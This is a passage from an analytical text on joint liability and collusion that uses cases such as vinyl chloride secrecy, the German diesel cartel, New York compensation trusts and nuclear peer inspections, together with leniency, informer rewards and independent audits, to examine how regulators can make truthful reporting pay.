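A hostage has its own risks. Birch could use the log to demand money from Alder even if Alder has kept its word, and a raid on either office could expose both firms. The threat also has to be believable, but Birch gains nothing directly by releasing the log after Alder has broken its word. Birch may still release it out of anger or to warn its other partners, so hostages probably work best among people who expect to keep dealing with one another.

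### Sharing a judgment

Courts enforce some agreements among jointly liable parties. In American antitrust cases, defendants sued together for fixing prices may sign a *judgment-sharing agreement*, which sets out how they will divide the damages if they lose.

Antitrust defendants sign side contracts because the law can divide the damages among them very unevenly. A winning plaintiff receives three times its loss and can collect the whole amount from any one defendant. In 1981, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays more than its share cannot make the others reimburse it. If some defendants settle early, the court triples the loss and then subtracts only what they paid, leaving the other defendants liable for the rest.

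Suppose three firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of sales overcharged a customer by 100, and damages would be three times that, or 300. If the first settles for 40 and the second for 20, the smallest firm faces the remaining 240, although its share based on sales would be 60. Each firm therefore wants to settle before the others, even if it thinks the case against it is weak.

The customer benefits from this race. If it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, going to trial against all three firms is worth 120 on average. By accepting 40 from the first firm, it gets 40 plus a 40 per cent chance of collecting the remaining 260, for an average total of 144.

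A judgment-sharing agreement usually divides the damages by market share. It may also require any firm that settles to make the customer give up that firm's full share of the claim. If the largest firm then offers 40, the customer has to give up 150 of the 300. Accepting would give it 40 plus an expected 60 from trial against the other two firms, less than the 120 it expects from trial against all three, so it will hold out for at least 60. The other two firms no longer have to worry that the largest will settle and leave them to pay its share.

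Courts have generally allowed such agreements. The law does not require defendants to reimburse one another, but they may still promise to. A plaintiff who goes to trial against everyone can still collect the full 300, and a small firm with a good defence is under less pressure to settle. Unlike the side contracts discussed so far, these agreements do not require anyone to lie.

An agreement to share damages can keep information from the plaintiff. A firm that settles early often agrees to hand over documents and make its employees available as witnesses, so an agreement that makes early settlements more expensive also delays this help. It may weaken deterrence too. If firms know before they fix prices that they will be able to share the damages, each has less reason to fear that another will settle first and leave it to pay.

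### Pooling information through lawyers

Co-defendants may also want to compare what they know. A client who shows an outsider a confidential letter from its lawyer normally loses the right to keep that letter from its opponents. The *common-interest privilege* is an exception for parties with separate lawyers and a shared legal interest. American courts trace it to an 1871 Virginia criminal case in which several men accused of the same conspiracy had consulted their lawyers together.

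Suppose residents sue Alder and Birch over solvents in the groundwater. Under the privilege, the firms' lawyers can exchange notes of interviews with employees, share their opinions of the case and commission joint research. The residents cannot demand to see these communications, and each firm generally needs the other's consent to release what the other contributed. Courts allow this because lawyers defend their clients better when they know all the facts, and because each firm would otherwise have to pay separately for the same work or prepare its case without knowing what the other will say.

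The privilege covers communications but not facts, so the residents can still demand Birch's tank records and question its engineers under oath. The firms lose the privilege if they use their lawyers to carry out a fraud, so it would not protect a plan to send the insurer false reports.

These limits may not help much in practice. Suppose neither firm's tank records alone show where the leak began, but a consultant who compares them for the lawyers finds that it must have started at Birch. The residents can ask for both sets of records, but they may never see the comparison and might not know enough to make it themselves. Meetings between the lawyers also let the firms align their accounts without anyone telling an outright lie, and a judge who sees only a list of withheld documents will have trouble noticing.

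Bank of America and Countrywide, a mortgage lender it was buying, shared legal advice before their merger closed, and an insurer suing them wanted to see it. In 2016, New York's highest court ruled that shared advice stays privileged only if the parties are in a lawsuit or reasonably expect one. It thought a broader rule would hide too much evidence and be open to abuse. Some other American courts do not require a current or expected lawsuit, so firms there may be able to share legal advice about a risk before it has harmed anyone.

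Judgment sharing makes it safer for firms to pool information in this way. Without an agreement on how to divide the damages, Alder has good reason to prove that the leak came from Birch, and Birch would be unwise to share its engineers' interviews with Alder's lawyers. Once the firms have fixed their shares, neither can pay less by blaming the other, and both do better if the residents cannot prove where the leak began.

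## Industries that kept risks from their regulators

Competing companies can agree on what outsiders will learn about their risks. In the early 1970s, American and European makers of vinyl chloride confidentially shared evidence that it caused cancer in rats. From 2009, three German carmakers coordinated the design of their diesel exhaust-cleaning systems. No rule in either industry made one firm pay for harm another caused. By contrast, New York employers who jointly insured their workers against injury were liable for one another's losses, as were the companies that run America's nuclear reactors. The employers' insurance funds hid large deficits until they failed. The reactor operators inspect one another and have kept the results from the public, though not from their regulator.

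### Vinyl chloride and the rats in Bologna

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and packaging. In 1954, the American producers' trade group, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, advised keeping the air in factories below 500 parts per million (ppm). Dow Chemical reported in 1961 that animals had suffered slight liver damage at 100 ppm, and it recommended a limit of 50 ppm. But 500 ppm remained the usual limit, and in 1971 it became the legal one. By then an Italian scientist, P. L. Viola, had found cancers in rats that breathed 30,000 ppm.

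Four European producers helped pay for a larger study by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna, and the Americans wanted his results before designing their own study. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Vinyl Chloride Chronology*, a 1974 press release, gives the industry's account of what followed. The Europeans offered to cooperate if the Americans promised to disclose nothing without permission, and the Americans agreed in December 1972 "with great reluctance". On 30 January 1973, the Americans heard that rats had developed liver and kidney tumours at 250 ppm, half the legal limit.

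Scientists often keep one another's unpublished results confidential, and the Americans might not have seen these so early without agreeing to do so. But in the same month, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that studies dangers at work, asked for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. Companies were obliged to comply, according to *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues written for the European Environment Agency. According to the industry's chronology, which does not mention the request, the companies began arranging to brief the government in March, obtained the Europeans' consent in June and met NIOSH on 17 July.

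Accounts differ on what the industry told NIOSH that day. Soffritti and colleagues write that it mentioned the tumours Viola had found at 30,000 ppm but not those Maltoni had found at 250 ppm. They follow *Deceit and Denial* (2002), by Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, the best-known history of the affair. The association's own notes of the meeting contradict this account. According to Best's *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (1973), a NIOSH scientist asked about the European study, and David Duffield of the British company ICI gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared.

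George Best worked for the association, so his notes are not neutral evidence. But he marked them confidential and sent them to the companies within three days, six months before any deaths became public. This makes it less likely that he invented the answer to protect the industry later.

Even on Best's account, the companies volunteered little. Duffield began by saying that the European study had produced "some tumors" but no firm conclusions, and that there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health. He gave the figure of 250 only when asked. The notes do not record anyone telling NIOSH that some of the tumours were in the liver and kidneys. If the notes are right, the companies kept the most important number from the government for five and a half months, then disclosed it but played it down.

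Markowitz and Rosner's book has been disputed in court. Markowitz was an expert witness for a chemical worker with liver cancer. The companies' lawyers hired another historian, Philip Scranton, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing Markowitz and Rosner of misrepresenting evidence and breaching professional ethics. The lawyers also subpoenaed five of the scholars who had reviewed the manuscript for the publisher. Wiener (2005), in *The Chemical Industry Attack on 2 Historians*, dismisses Scranton's complaint that Markowitz and Rosner knew who their reviewers were, and points out that the book had eight outside reviewers instead of the usual two or three. Markowitz and Rosner defend their account as accurate in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians* and promise to publish the documents behind it.

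Both historians took sides in litigation, so the documents matter more than either man's reputation. The documents support Markowitz and Rosner on the secrecy agreement, which the companies never denied, and on the delay, but they support the industry's account of the July meeting.

The secret mattered less after 23 January 1974, when the tyre and chemical company B. F. Goodrich announced that three workers at its PVC plant in Kentucky had died of angiosarcoma. This liver cancer was so rare that the United States had only 20 to 30 cases a year. Several such deaths in one factory would have been hard to explain away, so Goodrich probably had more to lose by staying silent than by disclosing them. Maltoni presented his results at a government hearing three weeks later. By October, regulators had cut the legal limit to 1 ppm. The industry had warned that this could cost up to $90 billion, but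 Soffritti and colleagues cite a later estimate of $278 million.

The producers shared an exposure limit, which gave them a common interest in silence even without joint liability. Evidence from any one factory could have forced all of them to install new equipment. The agreement still left each company free to act on what it knew. In February 1973, Dow told its customers that it kept its own plants at an average of 50 ppm and advised them to do the same. But it had been recommending that figure since 1961, so the results from Bologna may not have prompted this advice.

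Acting through an association also made it harder to hold any one company responsible. The family of Claude Taylor, a Monsanto worker who died of liver cancer in 2000, sued several producers over the association's safety data sheet. The 1972 edition still described 500 ppm as being well below any toxic level. Lipez (2009), in *Taylor v. American Chemistry Council*, found that Dow, Goodrich and Union Carbide had sat on the committee that drafted the sheet, but that nothing showed which company was responsible for which statement. The federal appeals court therefore rejected the fraud claim, in which the family had not named the association, without deciding whether the sheet was false. It also rejected a conspiracy claim because no evidence showed that the other companies knew what Monsanto was telling its workers.

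### Smaller tanks for German diesels

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many carmakers remove these gases by spraying the exhaust with a fluid that turns them into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust thoroughly takes a lot of fluid, so the car needs either a large tank, which takes up space, or frequent refills.

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen discussed how big the AdBlue tanks in their diesel cars should be and how far a car should go between refills. In July 2021, they settled a case with the European Commission, which imposed fines totalling €875 million on Volkswagen and BMW. Daimler paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the arrangement. According to *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, a 2022 brief by Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, the case was the first in which the Commission banned a cartel for cooperating on technical development.

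The Commission accused the companies of agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Such an agreement harms customers who would have paid for a cleaner car, but it does not show that the three conspired to break the emissions rules. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the agreement as collusion against a regulator that could not fully monitor exhaust emissions. In its model, a firm earns more by breaking the rules and can expect a smaller penalty if its competitors break them too.

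The penalty might be smaller for several reasons. A regulator who finds that one make of car is much dirtier than the rest knows that a better design is possible. If three leading makes are equally dirty, the regulator may conclude that the technology has reached its limit. Buyers are also less likely to punish one company for something its main rivals do as well.

Suppose one of three carmakers has a 25 per cent chance of a fine of 30 if it breaks the rules alone, and a 10 per cent chance if all three break them. A small tank increases a firm's profit by 5 if its competitors have large tanks and by 4 if they have small ones. A firm that keeps a large tank while its competitors switch to small ones loses 0.5 in sales.

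| One carmaker's average gain | The other two comply | The other two break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 0 | −0.5 |
| It breaks the rules | −2.5 | 1 |

No firm would break the rules alone, but if all three do, each gains 1 and none wants to go back to following them. The firms in this example need to talk to start cheating together, but they need no threats or payments to continue. This kind of agreement is more durable than the one between Alder and Birch, who each had to resist a reward for exposing the other. But it becomes less durable once a regulator offers a reward for confessing, as the Commission did.

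Ale-Chilet and colleagues estimate the effects with a model of the European car market from 2007 to 2018. They use sales and prices to infer what buyers will pay for each feature of a car and what the car costs to make, then calculate what firms would have sold and earned with different designs. They find that collusion substantially reduced the firms' expected penalties and left both the firms and car buyers better off. Society as a whole was worse off by between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, because the harm from the extra pollution exceeded the benefits of the smaller tanks.

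The fines came to about 56 per cent of the lowest estimate of the loss and 16 per cent of the highest. In a 2023 version of the paper, Ale-Chilet and colleagues put the loss at €0.73–2.51 billion, less than half the published figures. The loss is large in both versions, but neither estimate is precise enough for a court to work out what the fine should have been.

If buyers gained, they had little reason to complain, and the people breathing the exhaust could not have known which tank was too small. Unlike a price-fixing cartel, a cartel against a regulator may have no victims who know they were harmed, so its discovery depends more on testing or a confession.

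Ale-Chilet and colleagues suggest in their 2022 brief that environmental laws could include extra fines for joint violations. In the example, doubling the fine when all three firms break the rules would turn each firm's gain of 1 into a loss of 2, so each would do better to comply whatever the others did. The regulator would first have to distinguish an agreement from three firms independently making the same decision.

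### New York's workers' compensation trusts

American employers must pay the medical bills and lost wages of people injured at work. Most buy insurance for this. In New York, employers in the same industry could instead form a group trust and pay claims from their pooled contributions. Every member was *jointly and severally liable*, meaning that if the trust ran out of money, the state could in principle make any one member pay the claims of all the others.

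Members needed to watch their trust's estimate of what it would owe more than they needed to watch each other for carelessness. Roofers seem well suited to peer monitoring because they know which other roofers are careless, but an injured worker may draw benefits for decades, so a trust has to estimate its eventual costs. If the estimate is too low, the trust appears solvent and can charge less, which attracts more members. It may have enough cash to pay its bills for years before anyone notices the deficit.

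Insurance Journal (2008) reported in July that New York had closed 14 workers' compensation trusts and questioned the finances of another 22. Only 29 had no known funding problems. By 2010, 17 trusts had defaulted. The insolvent trusts' liabilities were close to $1 billion (InsuranceNewsNet, *Liabilities From Insolvent New York Workers' Comp Trusts Near $1 Billion*).

Members were colluding against the state if they knew about the deficits and kept quiet to enjoy low contributions, but they were among the victims if somebody else hid the deficits from them. The state's own lawsuit supports the second account. Its Workers' Compensation Board sued Compensation Risk Managers, a company that ran trusts for a fee, for at least $405 million, alleging fraud and the mismanagement of eight trusts. Such an administrator prepares the figures and earns more as a trust grows, but the employers, not the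 administrator, must make up a deficit.

According to Courthouse News, some members made similar accusations in their own lawsuit. They said insurance agencies and brokers had placed them in a trust that the brokers knew was underfunded, without explaining that members would be liable for one another. But in InsuranceNewsNet's *Companies Ignored N.Y. Brokers' Group Self-Insurance Trusts Risk Warnings*, a broker who had lost clients to the trusts says that agents did warn employers about joint liability, and that the employers bought the cheapest cover anyway.

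All of these people had money at stake, and a lawsuit is only an accusation. Still, the state accused an administrator of the fraud, even though it was pursuing members for the deficits and had reason to blame them. The most likely explanation is that administrators misreported, at least in the eight trusts named in the lawsuit, and members asked too few questions. The case is therefore weak evidence that jointly liable parties collude, and somewhat better evidence that they may fail to keep watch.

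Their failure to watch is understandable, because a member who paid for a check would get only a small share of the savings. Suppose a trust has 300 equal members, and an independent actuary would charge $50,000 to check its accounts and would save it $3 million by finding a shortfall early. The members as a group should pay for the check, but a single member who paid for it would save only $10,000. In a group of two, each would save $1.5 million, so either would pay. Stiglitz's villagers could watch one another for free, but members of a large trust could not learn the state of its accounts by doing the same.

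New York then extended the liability to parties that were even less able to monitor the risks. According to WorkCompCentral's *New York*, a company that joined one trust became responsible for losses in every other trust. Thirteen trusts sued over assessments of $11 million for the debts of trusts that had defaulted. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Court Holds Up Assessments for Failed Workers’ Comp Trusts* (2008) reports that a judge in Albany told the board to justify the charges better. Charging a solvent trust for an unrelated trust's deficit after the fact could not have made it monitor that trust beforehand.

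The state eventually abandoned the system. Under New York State's *2022 New York Laws* (2022), employers may not form new groups, and private groups, with one exception, have not been allowed to insure any liabilities since 2012.

### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys insurance for its own reactors. If an accident does more harm than that insurance covers, a 1975 amendment requires every operator to contribute up to a fixed amount for each reactor it owns. Some people have proposed similar rules for AI developers.

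After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff borrowed from other operators. It then grades the plants and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives.

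The institute's best-known test was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but the company made few real changes. On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president, Zack Pate, told the company's leaders that their recovery plan would not work because the problem was how senior managers ran the business. In early 1988, the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The plant restarted the following year under new management.

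Peach Bottom shows that pressure from peers can be strong but may take years to work. The institute helped remove the leaders of a large company, which few regulators would try to do. But for years before that, it knew the plant was badly run and could not get it fixed, and it was the NRC that finally closed it.

Price-Anderson probably does not explain much of the pressure. In 1987, an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor takes in each week when it sells power at $30 per megawatt-hour. Operators also covered damage to one another's plants through mutual insurers, so they had more at stake than their liability under the Act. But after Three Mile Island, their greatest fear was that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power and close the reactors of operators who had done nothing wrong. Joseph Rees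 called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Like the vinyl chloride makers, the operators shared a regulator and a reputation and responded with secrecy, but they also used inspections.

In 1984, a campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for copies of the institute's reports. The institute had been sharing them with the NRC since 1982, as Edwards explains in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The NRC refused to release them, and eight years of litigation followed. The full D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals sided with the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992).

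Under the court's rule, the government may keep secret commercial or financial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally release to the public. An industry can therefore keep its voluntary safety reports secret by never publishing any.

There is a good argument for this secrecy. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that the reports draw on candid comments by plant employees. If newspapers could print those comments, employees might say less, and both the institute and the NRC would learn less. The Department of Justice says that in 1986 a lower court accepted a related argument, that disclosure would make it harder for the NRC to obtain such reports.

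The arrangement differs from the secrecy agreement over vinyl chloride because the NRC received the reports. But people who live near a reactor cannot tell whether the NRC acts on those reports. They have to trust the inspectors, who work for the industry, and the NRC, which needs the industry's cooperation to keep receiving reports.

### What four chosen cases can show

| | Vinyl chloride makers | German carmakers | New York trusts | US nuclear operators |
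|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were they liable for one another? | No, but they shared an exposure limit | No | Yes, without a fixed limit | Yes, up to $5 million per reactor in 1987 |
| What did they know? | The gas caused tumours in rats at half the legal limit | They could clean exhaust better | Administrators allegedly knew of deficits, but it is unclear how many members did | Which plants were badly run |
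| What did they agree? | To keep the results confidential | To limit tanks and refill distances | No known agreement among members | To inspect one another and keep the reports private |
| Who was kept in the dark? | Workers, and regulators for a time | Car buyers and probably regulators | The state, injured workers and probably most members | The public, but not the regulator |
| How did it come out? | Deaths at one plant, then documents from lawsuits | One member reported the others | Trusts ran out of money | The regulator learned of sleeping operators, but the reports stayed secret |

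The clearest agreements to keep quiet were in the two industries without joint liability. Firms will collude against a regulator if they all gain when it knows less, and a shared rule or reputation is enough to give them that interest. These cases therefore cannot show that joint liability causes concealment, but they do show that rival firms can organise it, sometimes in writing and for years, which laboratory dice games could not establish.

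The two industries without joint liability also do not show that such liability is harmless. People learn about concealment only when it fails, and joint liability may affect how often it fails. Suppose that 20 of 100 industries with joint liability hide a serious risk, but only two are found out, because informers would have to share the bill. Of another 100 industries without joint liability, ten hide such a risk and four are found out. A historian who counted the known cases would find twice as many without joint liability and might conclude that joint liability prevents concealment, when it had doubled it. If joint liability instead made exposure more likely, the known cases could make it look more harmful than it is.

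The cases were also chosen because they are well documented, mostly because of a lawsuit, a confession or a bankruptcy. An industry that watched its members carefully and had no accidents would leave few such records. The nuclear operators are a partial exception, but even their institute is best known for a plant that went wrong.

The effect of joint liability therefore has to be argued from incentives. If every vinyl chloride maker had owed a share of the others' cancer claims, Dow would have had more reason in the 1960s to press Goodrich to clean up its factory. By 1974, when the workers were already dead, the same rule would have given Dow a reason to pay Goodrich to say nothing. But telling the truth would also have cost Goodrich less, because its competitors would have paid part of the resulting claims. As with the leak at Birch, much would have depended on how likely the deaths were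 to become known anyway.

A better test would follow one industry through a change in its liability. In 1988, Congress raised the maximum nuclear operators could owe for one another's accidents from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. If shared liability makes firms watch each other, the institute should have pressed badly run plants harder after that. But the industry was already improving its safety in those years, and the court allowed the NRC to keep secret the inspection reports that might separate the two effects.

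## Rules that make truthful reporting pay

A principal can get the truth from colluding members by making it profitable for one of them to betray the others, through a reward or a release from joint liability. The principal can also remove any gain from lying together, which requires inspection or better contract terms.

### Releasing the first to report

When Birch had a hidden leak, Alder kept quiet partly because a report would have raised its own premium by 30. The insurer could promise not to raise the premium of the first firm to report. Alder would then report for a token reward, as it would under individual liability, unless Birch paid it not to.

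American antitrust law makes such a promise to the first member of a cartel to confess, who can escape criminal conviction, fines and prison. The Department of Justice created this leniency programme in 1978 and revised it in 1993 (Chassang and Ortner, 2022, *Regulating Collusion*). But confessing also exposed a firm to lawsuits from the cartel's customers, in which it was liable for triple the damages caused by the whole cartel (American Antitrust Institute, 2021). The law firm Anderson Kill quotes Senator Hatch's warning that firms had to weigh these "potential ruinous consequences" before coming forward.

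Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA), a successful leniency applicant owes customers only the actual harm from its own sales, not triple damages. In return, it must help those customers sue the other cartel members by telling them everything it knows, handing over its documents and doing its best to produce witnesses. The Act was temporary until Congress made it permanent in 2020.

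Suppose Alder and Birch have fixed the price of solvents. Each made half the sales, and together they overcharged customers by 100. If the customers sue, they can collect 300, and each firm expects to pay half. The government also fines each firm 40, but excuses the first to confess. If neither confesses, the government still has a 30 per cent chance of finding out. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first.

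| Alder's average bill | Birch stays silent | Birch confesses |
|---|---|---|
| No release: Alder stays silent | 57 | 190 |
| No release: Alder confesses | 150 | 170 |
| With release: Alder stays silent | 57 | 290 |
| With release: Alder confesses | 50 | 170 |

Without the release, neither firm wants to confess first, because confessing would replace a 30 per cent chance of paying 190 with a certain payment of 150. With the release, the first firm to confess pays 50, and the other owes the remaining 250 plus its fine. Alder and Birch now each do better by confessing, whether or not the other does, so each hurries to confess first.

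If the chance of discovery were only 20 per cent, silence would cost each firm 38 on average, and two firms that trusted each other completely would still keep quiet. But Alder would confess if it saw more than a one-in-eleven chance that Birch would. Without the release, Alder would confess only if it put that chance above 85 per cent. Chassang and Ortner describe leniency similarly, saying that a firm does best to stay silent if it is sure the others will, but that confessing is safer if it has doubts.

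The release doesn't change what the two firms pay in total, which is 340 if Alder confesses alone and an average of 114 if both keep quiet. They still gain as a pair by hiding the cartel, so the coalition incentive constraint still fails. The release works by moving 100 of the bill from the firm that confesses to the one that doesn't, which makes their agreement harder to enforce.

The release may reduce what the customers recover, since they can no longer collect the whole 300 from Alder. This makes no difference if Birch can pay the rest, because ACPERA leaves the other members' joint liability intact. If Birch has only 120, the customers get 170 instead of 300. But without a confession, they would have had only a 30 per cent chance of collecting 300, or 90 on average. The release therefore leaves them better off if it persuaded Alder to confess, and worse off if Alder would have confessed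 anyway.

European law gives victims more protection. Article 11 of the EU damages directive makes a firm with immunity from fines liable to its own customers and suppliers. Other victims can claim from it only if they cannot get full compensation from the other cartel members. Suppose Alder has immunity and full compensation is 100, half of it owed to Alder's customers. If Birch can pay only 20 of the other 50, Alder has to pay the remaining 30. A firm with poor partners therefore has less reason to confess in Europe, because it may have to cover their shortfall.

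Competition Policy International's *Why ACPERA Isn't Working and How to Fix It* (2019) argues that ACPERA fails to encourage confessions because applicants cannot tell in advance whether they will qualify. Winston & Strawn's *A Report from the Trenches on the Litigation Hazards of ACPERA* says that a court has to decide whether the firm's help to the customers was satisfactory, and that it confirms the release only after a trial verdict. Only one court had found a firm's cooperation satisfactory and limited its damages when Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* appeared. In the example, if Alder expected Birch to stay silent, it would have to be at least 93 per cent sure of getting the release before it would confess.

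Winston & Strawn add that most big cases settle before trial, for sums that do not reflect joint liability or triple damages. If so, the release is worth less than the table suggests. Article 11 avoids some of the uncertainty by attaching its limit to the immunity itself. But it does not require the firm to help the victims in return, so they may find it harder to prove their case against the other firms.

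### Rewards for informers

A release from liability can reduce what a member owes but cannot give it a profit. Some governments also pay informers. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2012) mentions rewards for exposing cartels in South Korea and Britain, and for exposing fraud against the government in the United States.

Alder and Birch could profit from a staged accusation when the insurer's reward was larger than what the accused firm paid. If the reward comes entirely out of a fine on the accused, they can at best break even, because one firm pays whatever the other receives.

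Even if the firms only break even on each report, they could take turns accusing each other, so that over time each received as much as it paid and the fines no longer deterred them. Bigoni and colleagues therefore note that the reward should be well below the fines on the other members. The reward should also depend on what the principal collects. If Birch is fined 100 but has only 20, and the government still pays Alder 80, the pair gains 60.

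If the reward is smaller than the fine, Birch will pay more for Alder's silence than Alder can earn by reporting, which is also why the insurer's cross-reports failed. But bribery can become too expensive when many people know about the violation. Suppose 20 of Birch's engineers know about a violation that would cost the firm 100, and the first to report it earns 10. Nobody can profit by staging a report, because the fine is ten times the reward. Birch would have to pay each engineer at least 10 to keep quiet, or at least 200 in all, so paying the fine would be cheaper.

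An employee who informs may lose much more than 10 if the firm fires her. U.S. law forbids employers to fire, demote, threaten or harass employees for reporting antitrust violations to the federal government or to a supervisor. Such a rule reduces the reward an employee needs to come forward, although she may doubt that it will protect her from a bad reference. Rivals outside the agreement have no job to lose and owe no share of the bill. They may notice that a competitor is spending too little on maintenance, but they rarely have the documents to prove it.

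Rewards may also tempt people to make false accusations, particularly against competitors. The principal can guard against this by paying only after independently confirming the accusation, or by making the accuser bet on a result, as the insurer did. Neither safeguard works well for a hazard that is hard to confirm and rarely causes an accident.

### Leniency and rewards in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues tested fines, leniency and rewards in 2007 with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Two players acted as competing firms and chose prices from 0 to 12 in each round. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but a player could earn 296 by undercutting a partner who charged 9. A pair formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, but neither player had to charge the agreed price. After each round, the pair had an 85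 per cent chance of playing another together.

In the version without enforcement, cartels were legal. In the others, the authority had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a cartel in each round and fined each member 200. Members could report their own cartel, either secretly before they saw each other's prices or openly afterwards. With fines alone, a player who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing. With rewards, that player also received the 200 that the partner paid.

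| | No enforcement | Fines alone | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| How often a pair had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| How often a member reported an existing cartel | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines discouraged cartels but raised the average price. When only the partner had cheated, 29 per cent of players reported the cartel openly, though this cost them 200 too. The threat of being reported seems to have kept partners loyal. In Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6 in a version where nobody could report. Alder and Birch could likewise use a regulator to keep each other loyal if each knew that the other would confess out of anger.

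Leniency further cut the number of cartels, by more than half, but those that survived charged high prices. This is partly because of how the researchers counted. A player who cheated usually reported the cartel at the same time, which ended it, so the low prices that followed did not count as cartel prices. But players were also less likely to cheat than when cartels were legal, perhaps because they had learned that a secret report would destroy trust for many rounds. The average price was about the same as with no enforcement, so buyers were no better off.

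With rewards, the average price fell well below the level without enforcement. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. Most players seem to have joined only to undercut their partner and collect the reward, which would explain why cartels formed slightly more often than under leniency.

The game's payoffs help explain why the reward was so effective. Suppose both players charge 9, and one betrayal would return them to the competitive price permanently. A player who stays loyal can expect about 1,067 points over the rest of the match, after fines. Undercutting the partner and reporting the cartel earns about 863 points under leniency and 1,063 with the reward. With the reward, staying loyal is therefore only slightly better, and only for a player who is almost certain that the partner will stay loyal too.

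Real firms might be better than these players at sustaining collusion when reporting is rewarded. No pair took turns reporting, although the reward equalled the fine and taking turns would have let them collude for free. But the players could discuss only prices and could not pay each other for silence, whereas managers can meet and arrange both turn-taking and payments. Bigoni and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which pricing decisions were not repeated and rewards deterred no more cartels than leniency did.

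Evidence from real cartels is limited because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Two studies that Bigoni and colleagues cite estimated the effect of leniency from changes in the number or duration of discovered cartels. Miller (2009) found that the American reform of 1993 deterred cartels, while Brenner (2009) found no significant increase in deterrence from the European programme of 1996. Both reforms came before ACPERA, so neither study shows whether a release from joint liability adds to deterrence.

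### Inspectors whom the firm does not choose

Releases and rewards depend on an insider willing to talk, but an insurer that inspects the tanks can catch Alder and Birch even if they trust each other completely. The two high-risk firms each saved 6 a year by claiming to be low-risk. If each can pay a fine of 50, a 12 per cent chance of catching the lie each year is enough to cancel that saving. Inspection changes the coalition incentive constraint itself, because no payment between the firms can change the condition of a tank. It also works when accidents are so rare that no firm could pay the surcharge needed to deter the same lie.

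However, the firms may make a deal with the inspector. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied how to prevent this in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit cost up to 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

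The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

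Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

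The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits might have achieved much less under a regulator that rarely punished anyone.

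Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could have bribed even an assigned auditor who was well paid.

The experiment studied collusion between an auditor and the firm it audits, so it does not show that jointly liable firms would stop covering for one another. It shows that a principal can make inspectors much more honest, which the principal would have to do before relying on them to check what a group of firms reported.

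An assigned inspector will still know less than a neighbour. This matters little when he can measure the danger, as he can with smoke from a chimney or the thickness of a tank wall. If he recognises only half of the bad tanks he sees, the insurer can make up for it by inspecting 24 per cent of firms a year instead of 12. But if he does not know what to look for, more visits will not help, and the insurer still needs someone inside the industry to tell it.

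### How much should each member owe for the others?

Contract terms can reduce the temptation to hide a failure, even without informants or inspections. Gangopadhyay and colleagues proposed capping the surcharge a borrower pays for a failed partner at the size of her own instalment. But a lower surcharge also gives her less reason to watch her partner.

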